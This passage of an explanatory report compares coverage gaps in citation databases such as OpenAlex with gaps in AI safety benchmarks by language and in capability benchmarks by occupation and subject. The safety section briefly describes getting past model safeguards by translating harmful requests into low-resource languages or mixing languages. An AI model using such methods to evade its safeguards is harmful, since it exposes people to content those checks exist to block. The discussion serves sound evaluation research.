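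The sample heavily over-represented articles in small languages, so Céspedes and colleagues weighted each article by the number of OpenAlex articles with the same language label. They estimated that 14.7 percent of labels were wrong and that English accounted for 68 percent of articles, not the 75 percent labelled as English. OpenAlex therefore has more linguistic variety than its records indicate.

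Most of the large labelling errors are non-English articles labelled as English. Céspedes and colleagues estimate that this affects about 5.5 million Chinese articles, 4 million Russian ones and 3.6 million Korean ones. The Chinese estimate is based on a sample in which just over 3 percent of the articles labelled English were in Chinese. The sample had at most 1,335 articles with that label, so the estimate rests on about 40 articles and could easily be off by a million or more. For German and French, more English papers are mislabelled as being in those languages than the reverse.

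OpenAlex mislabels the language of some articles because it runs a language-detection program on the abstract, or on the title if there is no abstract, and never on the full text. It can therefore label a Chinese article with an English abstract as English. Journals that add English abstracts to qualify for Scopus or Web of Science make this mistake more likely. The program can also detect only 55 languages. Serbian isn't one of them, so every article in Serbian gets the wrong label or none.

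The reliability of OpenAlex's language labels varies by language. Of the articles labelled Russian, 95.5 percent are in Russian, but the corrected total of Russian articles is nearly three times the number labelled, so a search by label would miss about two-thirds of them. Spanish labels are much more dependable, which Céspedes and colleagues attribute to the good records that Latin America's shared digital libraries and open repositories supply to OpenAlex. Chinese labels are the least reliable, with only 63.7 percent correct.

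These errors also undermine the remedy that the Leiden group proposed for Germany and France. An English-only average calculated from the whole of OpenAlex will include millions of Chinese and Russian papers, whose citations come largely from journals that OpenAlex may cover badly. China's average could then fall for the reason in the second row of the table, even though the English-only restriction was meant to prevent this.

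### The same papers in two databases

Label errors matter much less among papers that Web of Science also indexes. Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, matched records from 2021 to 2023 in OpenAlex and the three older Web of Science indexes. Among 5.9 million articles and reviews, the two databases gave different languages for only 0.6 percent. Yet Web of Science labelled 3,915 of these papers as Chinese and OpenAlex labelled 394, so the count for one language can differ almost tenfold even when the world total is unchanged.

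The databases also differ in what they count as an article. Mongeon and colleagues found 303,582 items that OpenAlex classed as articles or reviews of research and Web of Science classed as something else, including 67,435 book reviews. They checked 645 of these items, and OpenAlex was wrong about 603, including all 146 book reviews in the sample. Scholars seldom cite book reviews, so counting them as articles lowers the average citation count for the humanities, where most of them appear. A historian who writes many reviews would then look weaker, while one who writes none would look stronger because field normalisation compares each paper with that lowered average.

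University rankings need not change much when they move to OpenAlex, despite the many differences between the databases. About 2.5 million publications counted only in the OpenAlex edition of the Leiden Ranking, and 0.7 million only in the Web of Science edition. Yet the universities at the top were the same in both, and Dalhousie University came 15th in Canada in the Web of Science edition and 13th in the OpenAlex edition.

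The results are close because the ranking's makers tried to reproduce the older ranking as nearly as they could. They used about 9.3 million OpenAlex papers, all labelled English and from a core set of international journals, which excluded most of the non-English and local work that distinguishes OpenAlex. A university that changes its supplier but keeps its old selection rules will save the subscription fee, but it will judge its historians much as it did before.

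### China's false decline

Without such a filter, OpenAlex can badly distort the picture of a country's research. According to its records, China's output of English-language papers grew until it matched that of the United States in 2011, then fell steeply until 2016. Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth over the same years. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) investigated which trend was correct.

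They first considered whether OpenAlex had assigned foreign institutions to China by mistake. They found 301 Chinese institutions that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016. They checked the 50 with the most papers, and all were in China.

Zheng and colleagues then found that 4,506 journals with Chinese papers in OpenAlex in 2011 were absent in 2016. These journals had supplied about 41 percent of the 2011 papers, and some 92 percent of the papers in them came from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest bibliographic database. CNKI was the source of 60 to 70 percent of China's papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011, but of only 1.6 percent in 2016. When the researchers removed the CNKI papers, the rise and fall disappeared.

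The CNKI papers did not belong in a count of English-language work. Zheng and colleagues checked samples of 100 papers labelled English from each of seven years and found that 99 percent were in Chinese. OpenAlex had collected a large number of Chinese papers for about a decade, mislabelled them, and then stopped collecting them. It may have stopped because CNKI tightened access for users abroad, though Zheng and colleagues have only circumstantial evidence for this. Even when its coverage was best, OpenAlex had only a small and changing part of what CNKI held for China's two leading universities, Tsinghua and Peking.

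A policy analyst who trusted the OpenAlex figures could have concluded that Chinese science collapsed after 2011. A database that always leaves out the same journals understates a country's output but can still show whether that output is growing. Coverage that changes from year to year is more dangerous because it distorts the trend as well.

Zheng and colleagues also checked papers from Indonesia, France and South Korea. Many of the Indonesian papers labelled English were in another language, but few of the French and South Korean ones were. The Korean result is hard to reconcile with the 3.6 million mislabelled Korean articles that Céspedes and colleagues estimated. The results may differ because Zheng and colleagues could sample only papers that OpenAlex had linked to a South Korean institution, and many of the mislabelled ones may have no such link.

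Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis which found that more than 60 percent of articles in OpenAlex lacked full institutional data in October 2022, with the social sciences and humanities among the worst affected. OpenAlex works out a paper's country from its authors' institutions, so a paper with no institution listed can be in the database without counting towards the output of any university or country.

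### German institutions

Germany is a good place to measure how much these missing links matter today, because its institutions are well documented in both OpenAlex and Scopus. In *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, Lovakov and Sterligov (2026) started with 2,032 leading journals from all fields and found that OpenAlex had more publications than Scopus for 81 percent of them. They then kept only the 639 journals whose totals in the two databases differed by no more than about 5 percent, so that any remaining gap would come from how each database credits institutions.

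For 200 German institutions, OpenAlex had 6.8 percent fewer links between papers and institutions than Scopus, but the order of the institutions was nearly the same in both. Lovakov and Sterligov conclude that OpenAlex is suitable for comparing universities with one another, but not yet for evaluations that depend on absolute counts. If institutions were paid a fixed sum per paper, the average one would receive about 7 percent less using OpenAlex counts than using Scopus counts.

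Scopus is an imperfect standard too, because an institution's measured output depends on which of its entries are counted. In February 2026, the main entry for the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich had 202,000 documents. Adding the separate entries for the university's hospitals, departments and other units brought the total to 239,000. That 18 percent increase is more than twice the average difference between Scopus and OpenAlex. Only some institutions maintain separate entries for their units.

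### National databases

Norway has a national database of what its researchers publish in all fields, and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, has one for the social sciences and humanities. These databases are built from researchers' publications, whereas Web of Science is built from journals. They therefore include books from local publishers and articles in local languages, provided that these meet national or regional standards for scholarly work.

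Such a record lets us measure what the international databases miss without relying on a directory of journals. Aksnes and Sivertsen (2019) found that Web of Science covered 69 percent of Norway's recorded output and Scopus covered 72 percent. About 87 percent of the output was in English, so non-English publications can account for at most about 13 of the 31 percentage points missing from Web of Science. The remaining 18 or so points must be work in English, probably including many books and book chapters.

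Kulczycki and colleagues used national databases to compare the social sciences and humanities in eight European countries, including Norway and Flanders, in *Publication patterns in the social sciences and humanities* (2018). They found that publishing habits differed between countries even within one discipline, as they did for law in the Czech Republic and Finland. A database that favours English journal articles will therefore understate law by different amounts in those two countries, so the same correction would not work for both.

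Céspedes and colleagues point out that findings based on local sources such as national databases are hard to generalise beyond one place and time. These databases also follow different national rules about what counts as scholarly, and they generally record publications without the citations between them. They can therefore help correct a country's publication count, but they can't supply the 8 missing citations per paper in the invented example.

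Norway combines its record with the judgement of panels of researchers, who sort journals and publishers into levels. A paper in a top-level journal earns its university three times as many points as one at the ordinary level. Lovakov and Sterligov note that this sorting avoids relying too heavily on citation measures. A Norwegian-language journal can therefore earn credit without first being cited in Web of Science journals, although its editors still have to persuade a panel.

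### Do researchers change what they write?

Researchers whose careers depend on a database have a reason to publish the kind of work it includes. Many of the promotion policies that Lim and colleagues collected mention indexing, and Lovakov and Sterligov list Malaysia and Indonesia as countries that use Scopus directly in national evaluations. Türkiye's Council of Higher Education announced that it would use Scopus to monitor universities from 2026. In the invented country, if a ministry rewarded citations per paper, researchers could raise the score from 7.3 to 10 simply by no longer publishing in their own language.

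There is also good evidence that researchers are publishing a larger share of their work in English. Kulczycki and colleagues found that this share rose in all the countries they studied. They used national databases, which record local-language work too, so the rise reflects a real change in what researchers publish. A similar rise in Web of Science would be less convincing, because an international database can become more English just by changing its selection of journals.

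The evidence that indexing caused the change is much weaker. Researchers also write in English to work with colleagues abroad and to reach more readers, which the dental study gives them reason to do. They would have these motives even if no university counted publications. Separating the causes would require comparing researchers before and after a new indexing rule with similar researchers whom the rule didn't affect. Harzing's six professors built successful careers on work that Web of Science and Scopus barely covered, so the pressure can be resisted, although younger colleagues may face stricter rules.

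A change of topic would be a greater loss than a change of language. A specialist in Brazilian municipal government might turn to a subject that interests foreign editors, and their study of Brazilian towns would then go unwritten in any language. This shift is plausible but hard to prove, because even a complete national database records only the articles people wrote.

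## Which languages do AI safety evaluations cover?

Researchers can check a citation database's coverage against Ulrich's directory of journals. AI safety tests have no such directory, so researchers have to find the tests before they can work out which languages are covered, and the answer depends partly on where they look.

### Safety research

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, gathered nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. All came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for research on computers and language. About 28 percent were unrelated to the safety of language models, which left a little over 200.

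The researchers recorded each paper's topic, the languages it studied and whether it named those languages. To check their coding, pairs of researchers read the same papers and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was high, at least 0.8, for every question they measured this way.

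English was studied almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. These figures show that English remained dominant as the field expanded, but not that the bias worsened, because a gap between two counts can widen just because the field grows. For example, if a hypothetical field went from 6 English-only papers and 1 other to 100 and 17, the gap would grow from 5 to 83 while the English-only share stayed at about 86 percent.

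Papers that included languages other than English tended to cover many of them. The only paper that included Afrikaans also covered about 30 other languages. Such a paper can report a score for Afrikaans but has little room to cover what Afrikaans speakers find threatening or offensive. Papers on a single non-English language were 46 percent more likely than English-only papers to appear in workshops, which are usually easier to get into than the main conferences.

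About half of the English-only papers (50.6 percent) never mentioned English, while every paper on other languages named the languages it covered. Readers could easily assume that the results of those English-only papers apply to language models in general.

Yong and colleagues' survey also has a coverage problem, because it used one family of conferences and two keywords. They chose ACL venues because they believed these have the most linguistic variety, so the English share may be even higher at other AI conferences. The keywords could instead make the English share look too high, by missing work in other languages. Someone who builds a collection of hate speech in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger, may describe it as work on hate speech and never use the word "safety". The tenfold difference between English and Chinese is therefore a rough guide to the field, as a Web of Science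 count is to the world's research.

A second review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), searched more widely, using Google Scholar with a longer list of terms that included "toxicity detection" and "bias mitigation", and following up the references in an earlier survey. The 43 papers it included had datasets covering 111 languages, less than 2 percent of the languages people speak. Most of the 111 appeared far less often than Chinese (22 datasets), French (19) or Italian (18). Almost 90 percent of the datasets included at least one language from the group with the most digital text and tools, while under 8 percent included any from the group with virtually none, which contains most of the world's languages.

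The review was about languages other than English, so it can't confirm the tenfold figure. But Krasnodębska and colleagues report that 78.5 percent of the safety datasets in Röttger and colleagues' earlier survey were exclusively in English, so the dominance of English is not just a product of Yong and colleagues' two keywords. Both reviews used English searches, though, and would probably have missed a test described only in Korean or Portuguese.

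### Benchmarks for low-resource languages

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, examined 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, of which 27 measure safety and 10 measure capability. They scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on up to nine dimensions, including whether native speakers wrote the items, whether the harm categories came from local experience and whether the results appeared separately for each language. The totals ranged from 3 to 14 out of a possible 18.

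Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks concentrate on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 capability benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu included the capability benchmarks as examples of method, so the higher share doesn't mean that capability testing in general serves these languages well. Most of the ten were built for African, Indian or Latin American languages, and they don't include well-known English benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval. A random sample of capability benchmarks would surely have given a much lower share.

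AfroBench tests models in 64 African languages, and AmericasNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another in indigenous languages of the Americas, so it is possible to evaluate models in these languages. But Mustafa and Wu found that the indigenous languages of the Americas and the languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent from safety evaluation. For some languages, researchers have therefore measured how well models reason but not how they respond to harmful requests.

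A shortage of digital text doesn't fully explain which languages get a safety benchmark. Researchers often class Bengali as low-resource, but it has two benchmarks of its own in Mustafa and Wu's collection. Arabic and Indonesian also have dedicated ones. Mustafa and Wu found that the languages with the most native-authored tests tend to be those that some institution has invested in. AfriHate, a hate speech collection in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions and outside funding.

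A product's language list can also be much longer than the list of languages it has been tested in. DuoGuard, a filter that screens text for harmful content, supports 29 languages according to its developers, but they evaluated it in four, all high-resource.

### Dialects and mixed speech

A benchmark may include a language only in its formal written variety. People in Singapore combine English, Malay, Hokkien and Tamil within a sentence, and millions of South Asians mix Hindi and English online. Mustafa and Wu gave 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks a score of 0 for dialect and mixed-language speech, meaning that those benchmarks did not meaningfully cover either. The capability benchmarks did worse, with 8 of the 10 scoring 0.

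Only three benchmarks got the top score of 2. Two are from Singapore, where the government has invested in AI safety, and the third mixes languages to attack a model's safeguards. Some partial efforts are uneven. AraSafe contains 12,000 prompts collected from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt, so it covers Arabic in Morocco or Iraq less well than its size suggests.

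These scores involve a good deal of judgement. Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Wu rescored 12 of them without seeing the first scores. They gave the same score 51 percent of the time and were within one point of each other 92 percent of the time. Kappa was 0.43 overall, which is moderate, and only 0.21 for dialect. Most disagreements were by a single point, which is the difference between a benchmark that makes no allowance for dialect and one that makes some. They then tightened the definitions and applied them to every benchmark, but the agreement figures come from before that revision. The count of 18 could easily be off by a few, but only much larger errors would overturn the finding that few safety benchmarks treat dialect as a main concern.

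### Hausa, Swahili and French

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) tests whether multilingual safety datasets cover each of their languages about equally well. It examines the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 datasets separately, some meant for training and others for testing, and compares the description of each part in the dataset's paper with the files its makers released. It counts a dataset once for each of the three languages it contains and adds one study that reused existing prompts, which gives 7 entries for Hausa, 10 for Swahili and 8 for French.

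Seven entries for Hausa sounds like a fair amount, but most of them offer less than a reader would expect:

- NaijaOffens advertises 17,150 labelled tweets, but the folder that should hold them doesn't exist.
- AfriSenti's labels record the sentiment of a tweet and give no information about harm.
- The makers of HOC, a collection of offensive posts, share it only on request and never state its size.
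- LSR has 14 Hausa test questions, all by one author, with no review by another native speaker.
- TukaBench has 986 Hausa prompts according to its paper and 300 in its public release.
- UbuntuGuard's makers set a minimum of 70 for translation quality. Their Hausa policy documents scored 66.37, and they released them anyway. The same process gave 93.30 for Swahili.

The seventh, AfriHate, has 6,644 Hausa tweets labeled for hate and abuse. It does not measure how a model responds to a Hausa speaker who asks about suicide.

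Onuoha and colleagues also sorted the material into six kinds of harm. In the table, "native" means that people wrote the text in that language, and "adapted" means that translators adjusted it to the local culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Native and translated |
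| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Machine-generated or translated | Native | Translated |

French has material for all six harms, while Hausa has none of any kind for two of them. But coverage depends on more than the amount of text available in a language. Swahili has native material on misinformation, which French lacks, because researchers in Kenya built a collection around an election.

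Swahili has the most entries of the three languages, with ten, but four of them draw on the same pool of tweets. One of the four has 101,014 labelled items and consists of three earlier collections with new labels. Adding up the sizes of these four datasets would count the same tweets several times, much as Google Scholar can list one article twice. The overlap also means that the datasets are not independent tests of a model.

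Another Swahili entry comes from an international exercise that Kenya's AI safety institute contributed to. It tests whether a model that can use software tools will commit fraud or leak private information. Onuoha and colleagues consider it careful work, but it covers none of the six harms in the table. Someone who heard that a national institute had tested Swahili could easily assume that the language was well covered.

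One person judged each entry, although the team reviewed the doubtful cases together. Having a single judge matters more for the ratings of how severe a gap is than for facts such as a missing folder. The choice of languages is a bigger limitation. Onuoha and colleagues needed languages that appear in several datasets, and they note that Hausa and Swahili are among the three African languages with the most speakers. A language that appears in no dataset could not have been chosen, so coverage is probably worse for most African languages than for Hausa.

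### What developers test and report

AILuminate has added French and Chinese since its English-only first version, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. MLCommons had yet to add Hindi, the fourth language in its original plan, or Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. These five would bring the total to eight. Neither the current list nor the planned one includes Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese, Bengali or any language native to Africa.

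Evaluations may cover Tamil and Malay partly because of Singapore, where both are official languages and public bodies have funded a lot of multilingual testing. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led an exercise with institutes and government offices from Japan, Kenya, France and elsewhere, in which the partners translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Another Singaporean agency brought together over 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in models' answers in regional languages.

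AI companies test their own models before release, and their technical reports and system cards (longer versions of model cards) are the main public record of this testing. Yong and colleagues checked the reports for leading models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Of the 24 models with a report, 20 supported a wide range of languages. The reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers) for only 5. Some of the other companies may have done such work without reporting it, but customers would have no way to know.

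The cards of late 2026 are much longer, but it can still be hard to tell which languages a safety score covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports multilingual performance in its capabilities chapter on two tests, GMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, and MILU, which covers Indian languages. Both measure knowledge, so a high score in Hindi doesn't show how the model would respond to a harmful request in Hindi. The safeguards chapter is organised by type of harm and length of conversation, and any results by language would come under those headings. Anthropic has since upgraded the model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

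OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, describes main safety tests based on difficult conversations that real users had with OpenAI's models. It reports separately on users under 18, images and tasks in which the model takes actions. Since people use ChatGPT all over the world, the conversations may well be in many languages, but the description of the tests doesn't name any. Nor does the description of the jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Readers therefore can't tell from an overall score how many of the conversations, if any, were in Hindi, for example. When a paper never mentioned English, Yong and colleagues could look up its datasets to see which language it had studied. Outsiders can't do that here because OpenAI's test conversations are not public.

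### Weapons and hacking

The tests for some of the gravest dangers seem to have the narrowest language coverage. The Frontier Model Forum reports that evaluations and public benchmarks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for advanced cyberattacks are "especially concentrated in English". It gives no counts, but its members build and run such tests, so it is well placed to know, and it has no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in their work.

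Finding people to write these tests is hard. A Korean test on biological weapons needs authors who know the relevant biology and are fluent in Korean. An ordinary translator may miss an error that makes a laboratory procedure harmless, and a biologist who doesn't read Korean can't grade the answers.

Secrecy makes tests of dangerous capabilities, such as bioweapons knowledge, harder to translate. The questions can contain dangerous details, so developers increasingly keep them private. Every extra translator, translation service or annotation platform adds a risk of leaks, and export control laws may restrict who can see the material in another country. Developers of bioweapons tests therefore can't recruit volunteers across fifteen countries, as developers of hate speech tests can.

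These tests also need more than translated questions. They are meant to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, so testers have to know what the person could find by other means, such as a web search. If searching in Korean turns up less than searching in English, the same answer from a model would give more uplift to someone who reads only Korean. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a separate baseline for each language for this reason.

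English-only tests can also underestimate what a model knows. Some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages, and a model may recall it more readily when asked in that language. The choice of test languages therefore affects measurements of both dangerous capabilities and how reliably a model refuses.

### Speakers, users and attackers

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Twenty languages are less than 0.3 percent of the total, but they can account for a far larger share of people, because the 20 largest are the mother tongues of roughly half the world's population. A benchmark's measured coverage therefore depends on whether one counts languages or speakers, just as a citation database's coverage depends on whether one counts journals or articles.

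Some widely spoken languages appear in safety datasets less often than smaller ones. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, according to Mustafa and Wu, but it isn't among the ten languages that Krasnodębska and colleagues found most often. Italian has fewer than a third as many native speakers as Bengali, but it ranks third on their list, after Chinese and French and ahead of Spanish, Arabic and Hindi.

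For everyday harms, such as bad advice to someone in distress, it would be best to measure coverage against the number of people who use a given model in each language. The number of native speakers is only a rough substitute, because it includes people who have never used AI and leaves out the many who write to a model in a second language. A company with few Bengali-speaking users might have a good reason to test Italian first, but outsiders could judge this only if the company published which languages its users write in.

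For deliberate misuse, coverage should be measured against every language the model can understand, however few ordinary users write in it. An attacker who speaks English can use a translation program to send a request in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends broader language coverage for tests of deliberate attacks than for other tests. A model can understand more languages than its developer had in mind, because models pick up some languages from stray text in their training data. Yong and colleagues found that multilingual red-teaming mostly covers the languages in which developers later fine-tune their models, but an attacker has no reason to keep to those.

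## Which subjects and kinds of work do AI capability benchmarks cover?

Several studies have examined what kinds of work AI capability benchmarks cover by comparing them with O\*NET, a database maintained for the US government that describes 1,016 occupations. O\*NET records the tasks people do in each occupation and sorts them into 41 general activities that many jobs share, such as getting information or coaching others. Mongeon and Paul-Hus compared citation databases with Ulrich's in much the same way.

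### Benchmarks for AI agents

The most detailed comparison is *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026). It covers 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using software such as a web browser. Three of the benchmarks contained 68 percent of the 72,342 tasks. One of the three, WebShop, has 12,251 tasks, all about buying things from a simulated online shop.

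Because so many tasks were alike, Wang and colleagues mapped only 10,288 of them. They drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in small batches until new batches added little variety. They then gave each task to GPT-5 with the O\*NET categories and asked it to name every kind of work the task involved.

People checked some of the model's classifications. The main text describes two annotators and 90 tasks, while the appendix describes three graduate students and 20 tasks from each benchmark. Both report between 89 and 93 percent agreement with the model. Some disagreements came from vague tasks, such as "build a music recommendation system", which could count as media work or as programming.

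The benchmarks covered 56.5 percent of O\*NET's job families, or 13 of 23, and 85.4 percent of its general activities, or 35 of 41. A single task is enough for a family to count as covered, so these figures reveal little about how much testing each one gets. Most of the testing was in computing and mathematics, which by Wang and colleagues' calculation has 7.6 percent of US employment. Three other families got very little, although most of their work is done on computers:

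| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of mapped examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The shares in the last column are out of 19,179 examples, presumably because a task that belongs to two families counts twice. Law's share is about 58 examples. If GPT-5 had misclassified 1 percent of all the examples by putting them in other families when they belonged in law, it would have missed about 190 legal examples, more than three times as many as it identified. Legal occupations employ only about 1 percent of US workers, so an error of that size could account for law's entire shortfall. Management employs far more people, and its shortfall is much harder to explain by mapping errors.

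The study also left out benchmarks that ask for a single answer, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these already cover many small tasks in the neglected fields. The low figure for law therefore means that few benchmarks test whether an agent can do a piece of legal work from start to finish. There may still be many tests of legal knowledge.

Among the general activities, testing focused on getting information and working with computers. These account for 3.1 and 2.4 percent of US employment when each worker's job is split among activities according to their importance. There was little testing of activities that involve dealing with other people, although most jobs require them.

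### How the count depends on the method

Hudson (2026), who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, wanted to use public test results to shortlist models for banking. His paper, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, assigned ten times as many benchmarks (452) to the same 41 activities but found that they tested fewer of them (24). More than 300 of the benchmarks tested processing information. The 17 untested activities were all physical or managerial, including driving vehicles, coaching, negotiating and staffing.

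The two studies differ partly because Hudson assigned each benchmark according to what it mainly measures, whereas GPT-5 listed everything that each of Wang and colleagues' tasks involved. A task about scheduling a meeting might count only as computer use under the first method but as coordinating people under the second. Wang and colleagues also included benchmarks for simulated social situations and household robots.

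A single benchmark can cover as many activities as Hudson found across 452 benchmarks. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) linked 615 questions from business school cases to 24 of the 41 activities. One question asks whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who doesn't fit its collaborative culture. A good written answer shows that a model can reason about such a decision, but not that it could handle the doctor's reaction, which is also part of a manager's job.

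In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) matched 16 major benchmarks to a list of 55 fields with a model's help. To build the list, they had a model screen O\*NET for work done mainly on computers, grouped the remaining occupations, and added four newer fields. Together, the benchmarks missed 13 of the 55 fields. MMLU covered 26, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) covered 20, and SWE-bench (a programming benchmark) covered 5.

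| Tests examined | Reference list | Number covered |
|---|---|---|
| 43 agent benchmarks | 23 job families | 13 (57%) |
| The same 43 benchmarks | 41 general activities | 35 (85%) |
| 452 public benchmarks | 41 general activities | 24 (59%) |
| 615 business school questions | 41 general activities | 24 (59%) |
| 16 major benchmarks | 55 fields of computer work | 42 (76%) |

These percentages can't be compared directly because the lists differ in detail and scope. GDPval, a set of 220 professional assignments from OpenAI, covers 48 percent of Wang and colleagues' job families but only 29 percent of Sun and colleagues' fields. Sun and colleagues also had a reason to stress the gaps, since they were introducing a benchmark that covers all 55 fields. That full coverage is to be expected, because they drew up both the list and the benchmark.

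A benchmark can also exist without producing much evidence. Hudson found that few models had results on specialist tests of regulation and finance. His own ranking gives such tests little weight, because it multiplies three scores: how well the benchmark separates the best models, how many recent models have taken it, and how new those models are. A benchmark that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of

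0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054

An excellent test of banking compliance would barely affect the ranking if few developers ran it, so developers would have little reason to start using it. Hudson lists this as a limitation of his method.

### History, philosophy and the arts

Few people work as historians or philosophers, so occupational lists are less useful than broad academic benchmarks for judging coverage of the humanities. MMLU classes 13 of its 57 subjects as humanities, and these supply about a third of its test questions. But a third of the humanities questions are about professional law, and nearly a fifth ask whether the behaviour in a short scenario is morally wrong. MMLU also covers history, philosophy and religion, but it has no subject devoted to literature, linguistics, music or art. Every question is multiple choice, so a model never has to interpret a source or build an argument.

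About 41 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are in mathematics, and about 9 percent are in the humanities and social sciences combined. The benchmark includes only questions that had a definite answer and that the leading models of the time got wrong. Some humanities questions meet both conditions, such as one on translating an ancient inscription in Palmyrene, a form of Aramaic. A question about why a novel ends as it does would be excluded because it has no definite answer.

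History has several benchmarks of its own. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI reasoning in different branches of research, lists three for history and archaeology:

- HiST-LLM has 36,000 data points about more than 600 past societies, taken from a databank that historians and other researchers had already compiled.
- TimeTravel has 10,250 samples, checked by experts, for testing how well models analyse artefacts from 266 cultures.
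- LogogramNLP covers ancient writing systems, including cuneiform, Egyptian hieroglyphs and Linear A. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, so there is no correct translation to mark a model against.

The survey also found that researchers had run no systematic history or archaeology tests on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It names o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were already old when the survey appeared in June 2026. A subject can therefore have good benchmarks and still have no results for the models people use.

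*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) describes ProHist-Bench, a newer benchmark of specialist work that experts built around the examinations imperial China used to select officials. About 20 history professors and doctoral students provided the human scores, some working from memory and others with reference works. The best models were competitive with these historians at historical reasoning and at writing *celun*, the examinations' policy essays, but were far behind those with reference works at explaining terms and answering factual questions.

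The models did better on essays than on factual questions, which one might not have expected. Much of the factual gap may be due to the historians' use of reference works, since looking up an obscure official title is easier than remembering it. The essay result depends on how the essays were marked, because a fluent essay can earn credit for its structure even if a specialist would dispute its claims. The benchmark covers a single institution in one country, so it is weak evidence about how models would handle medieval European charters, for example.

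Philosophy appears even in a report on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. One task asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR included the task as a test of judgement, so the result is weak evidence of whether models can do original philosophy.

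Sun and colleagues' benchmark includes work in music, film and animation. In one task, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had to turn a recording into a score for 27 instruments. The marking scheme gave 30 percent each for pitch and rhythm and the rest for dynamics, instruments and layout, but only if the agent delivered a printable score, a music file and a screenshot. The agent exported the music file but didn't complete the other two, so it received zero before the marking program compared any notes. That result is fair for a professional assignment, but it doesn't show how well the model can transcribe music.

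These tasks also involve reproducing something that already exists. In their guidelines, Sun and colleagues reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because the result can't be checked objectively, and recommend asking for a copy of a particular game instead. The benchmark can therefore include tasks from the arts without testing whether a model can make anything original.

### Why programming gets so many tests

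Programming tasks are cheap to mark. SWE-bench gives a model a problem in real software to fix, then runs tests that show whether the repair works. Once written, the same tests can be used to mark any number of models. GDPval, by contrast, relies on human experts to judge the finished work, and they have to be paid again for each new model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" explains the choice of subjects better than employment or economic value does. They inferred this from the pattern of tasks and didn't ask the benchmarks' makers about their reasons. But Sun and colleagues' rules provide direct evidence that how a task can be scored affects whether it is selected. Sun and colleagues send a task back for redesign if the only proposed way to score it is to ask a model whether the result looks right.

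Programming also has plenty of freely available material. SWE-bench draws on public code from GitHub, and MMLU draws on questions from existing exams. Companies usually keep their management decisions private, and even years later it can be hard to tell whether a decision was right. Patel and colleagues got around this by using published business cases with instructors' solutions. HiST-LLM likewise relied on an existing databank. Much less material of this kind exists for interpreting poems.

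Benchmark makers' expertise probably matters too. Computer scientists can write and check a programming task themselves, but they need help with one about zoning law or orchestration. Sun and colleagues worked with more than 250 industry experts. The effect of expertise is hard to separate from the other two causes, because programming has all three advantages.

Testing programming heavily also makes sense because people in almost every field use software, so a model that programs well can help with many other kinds of work. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to each field.

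### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

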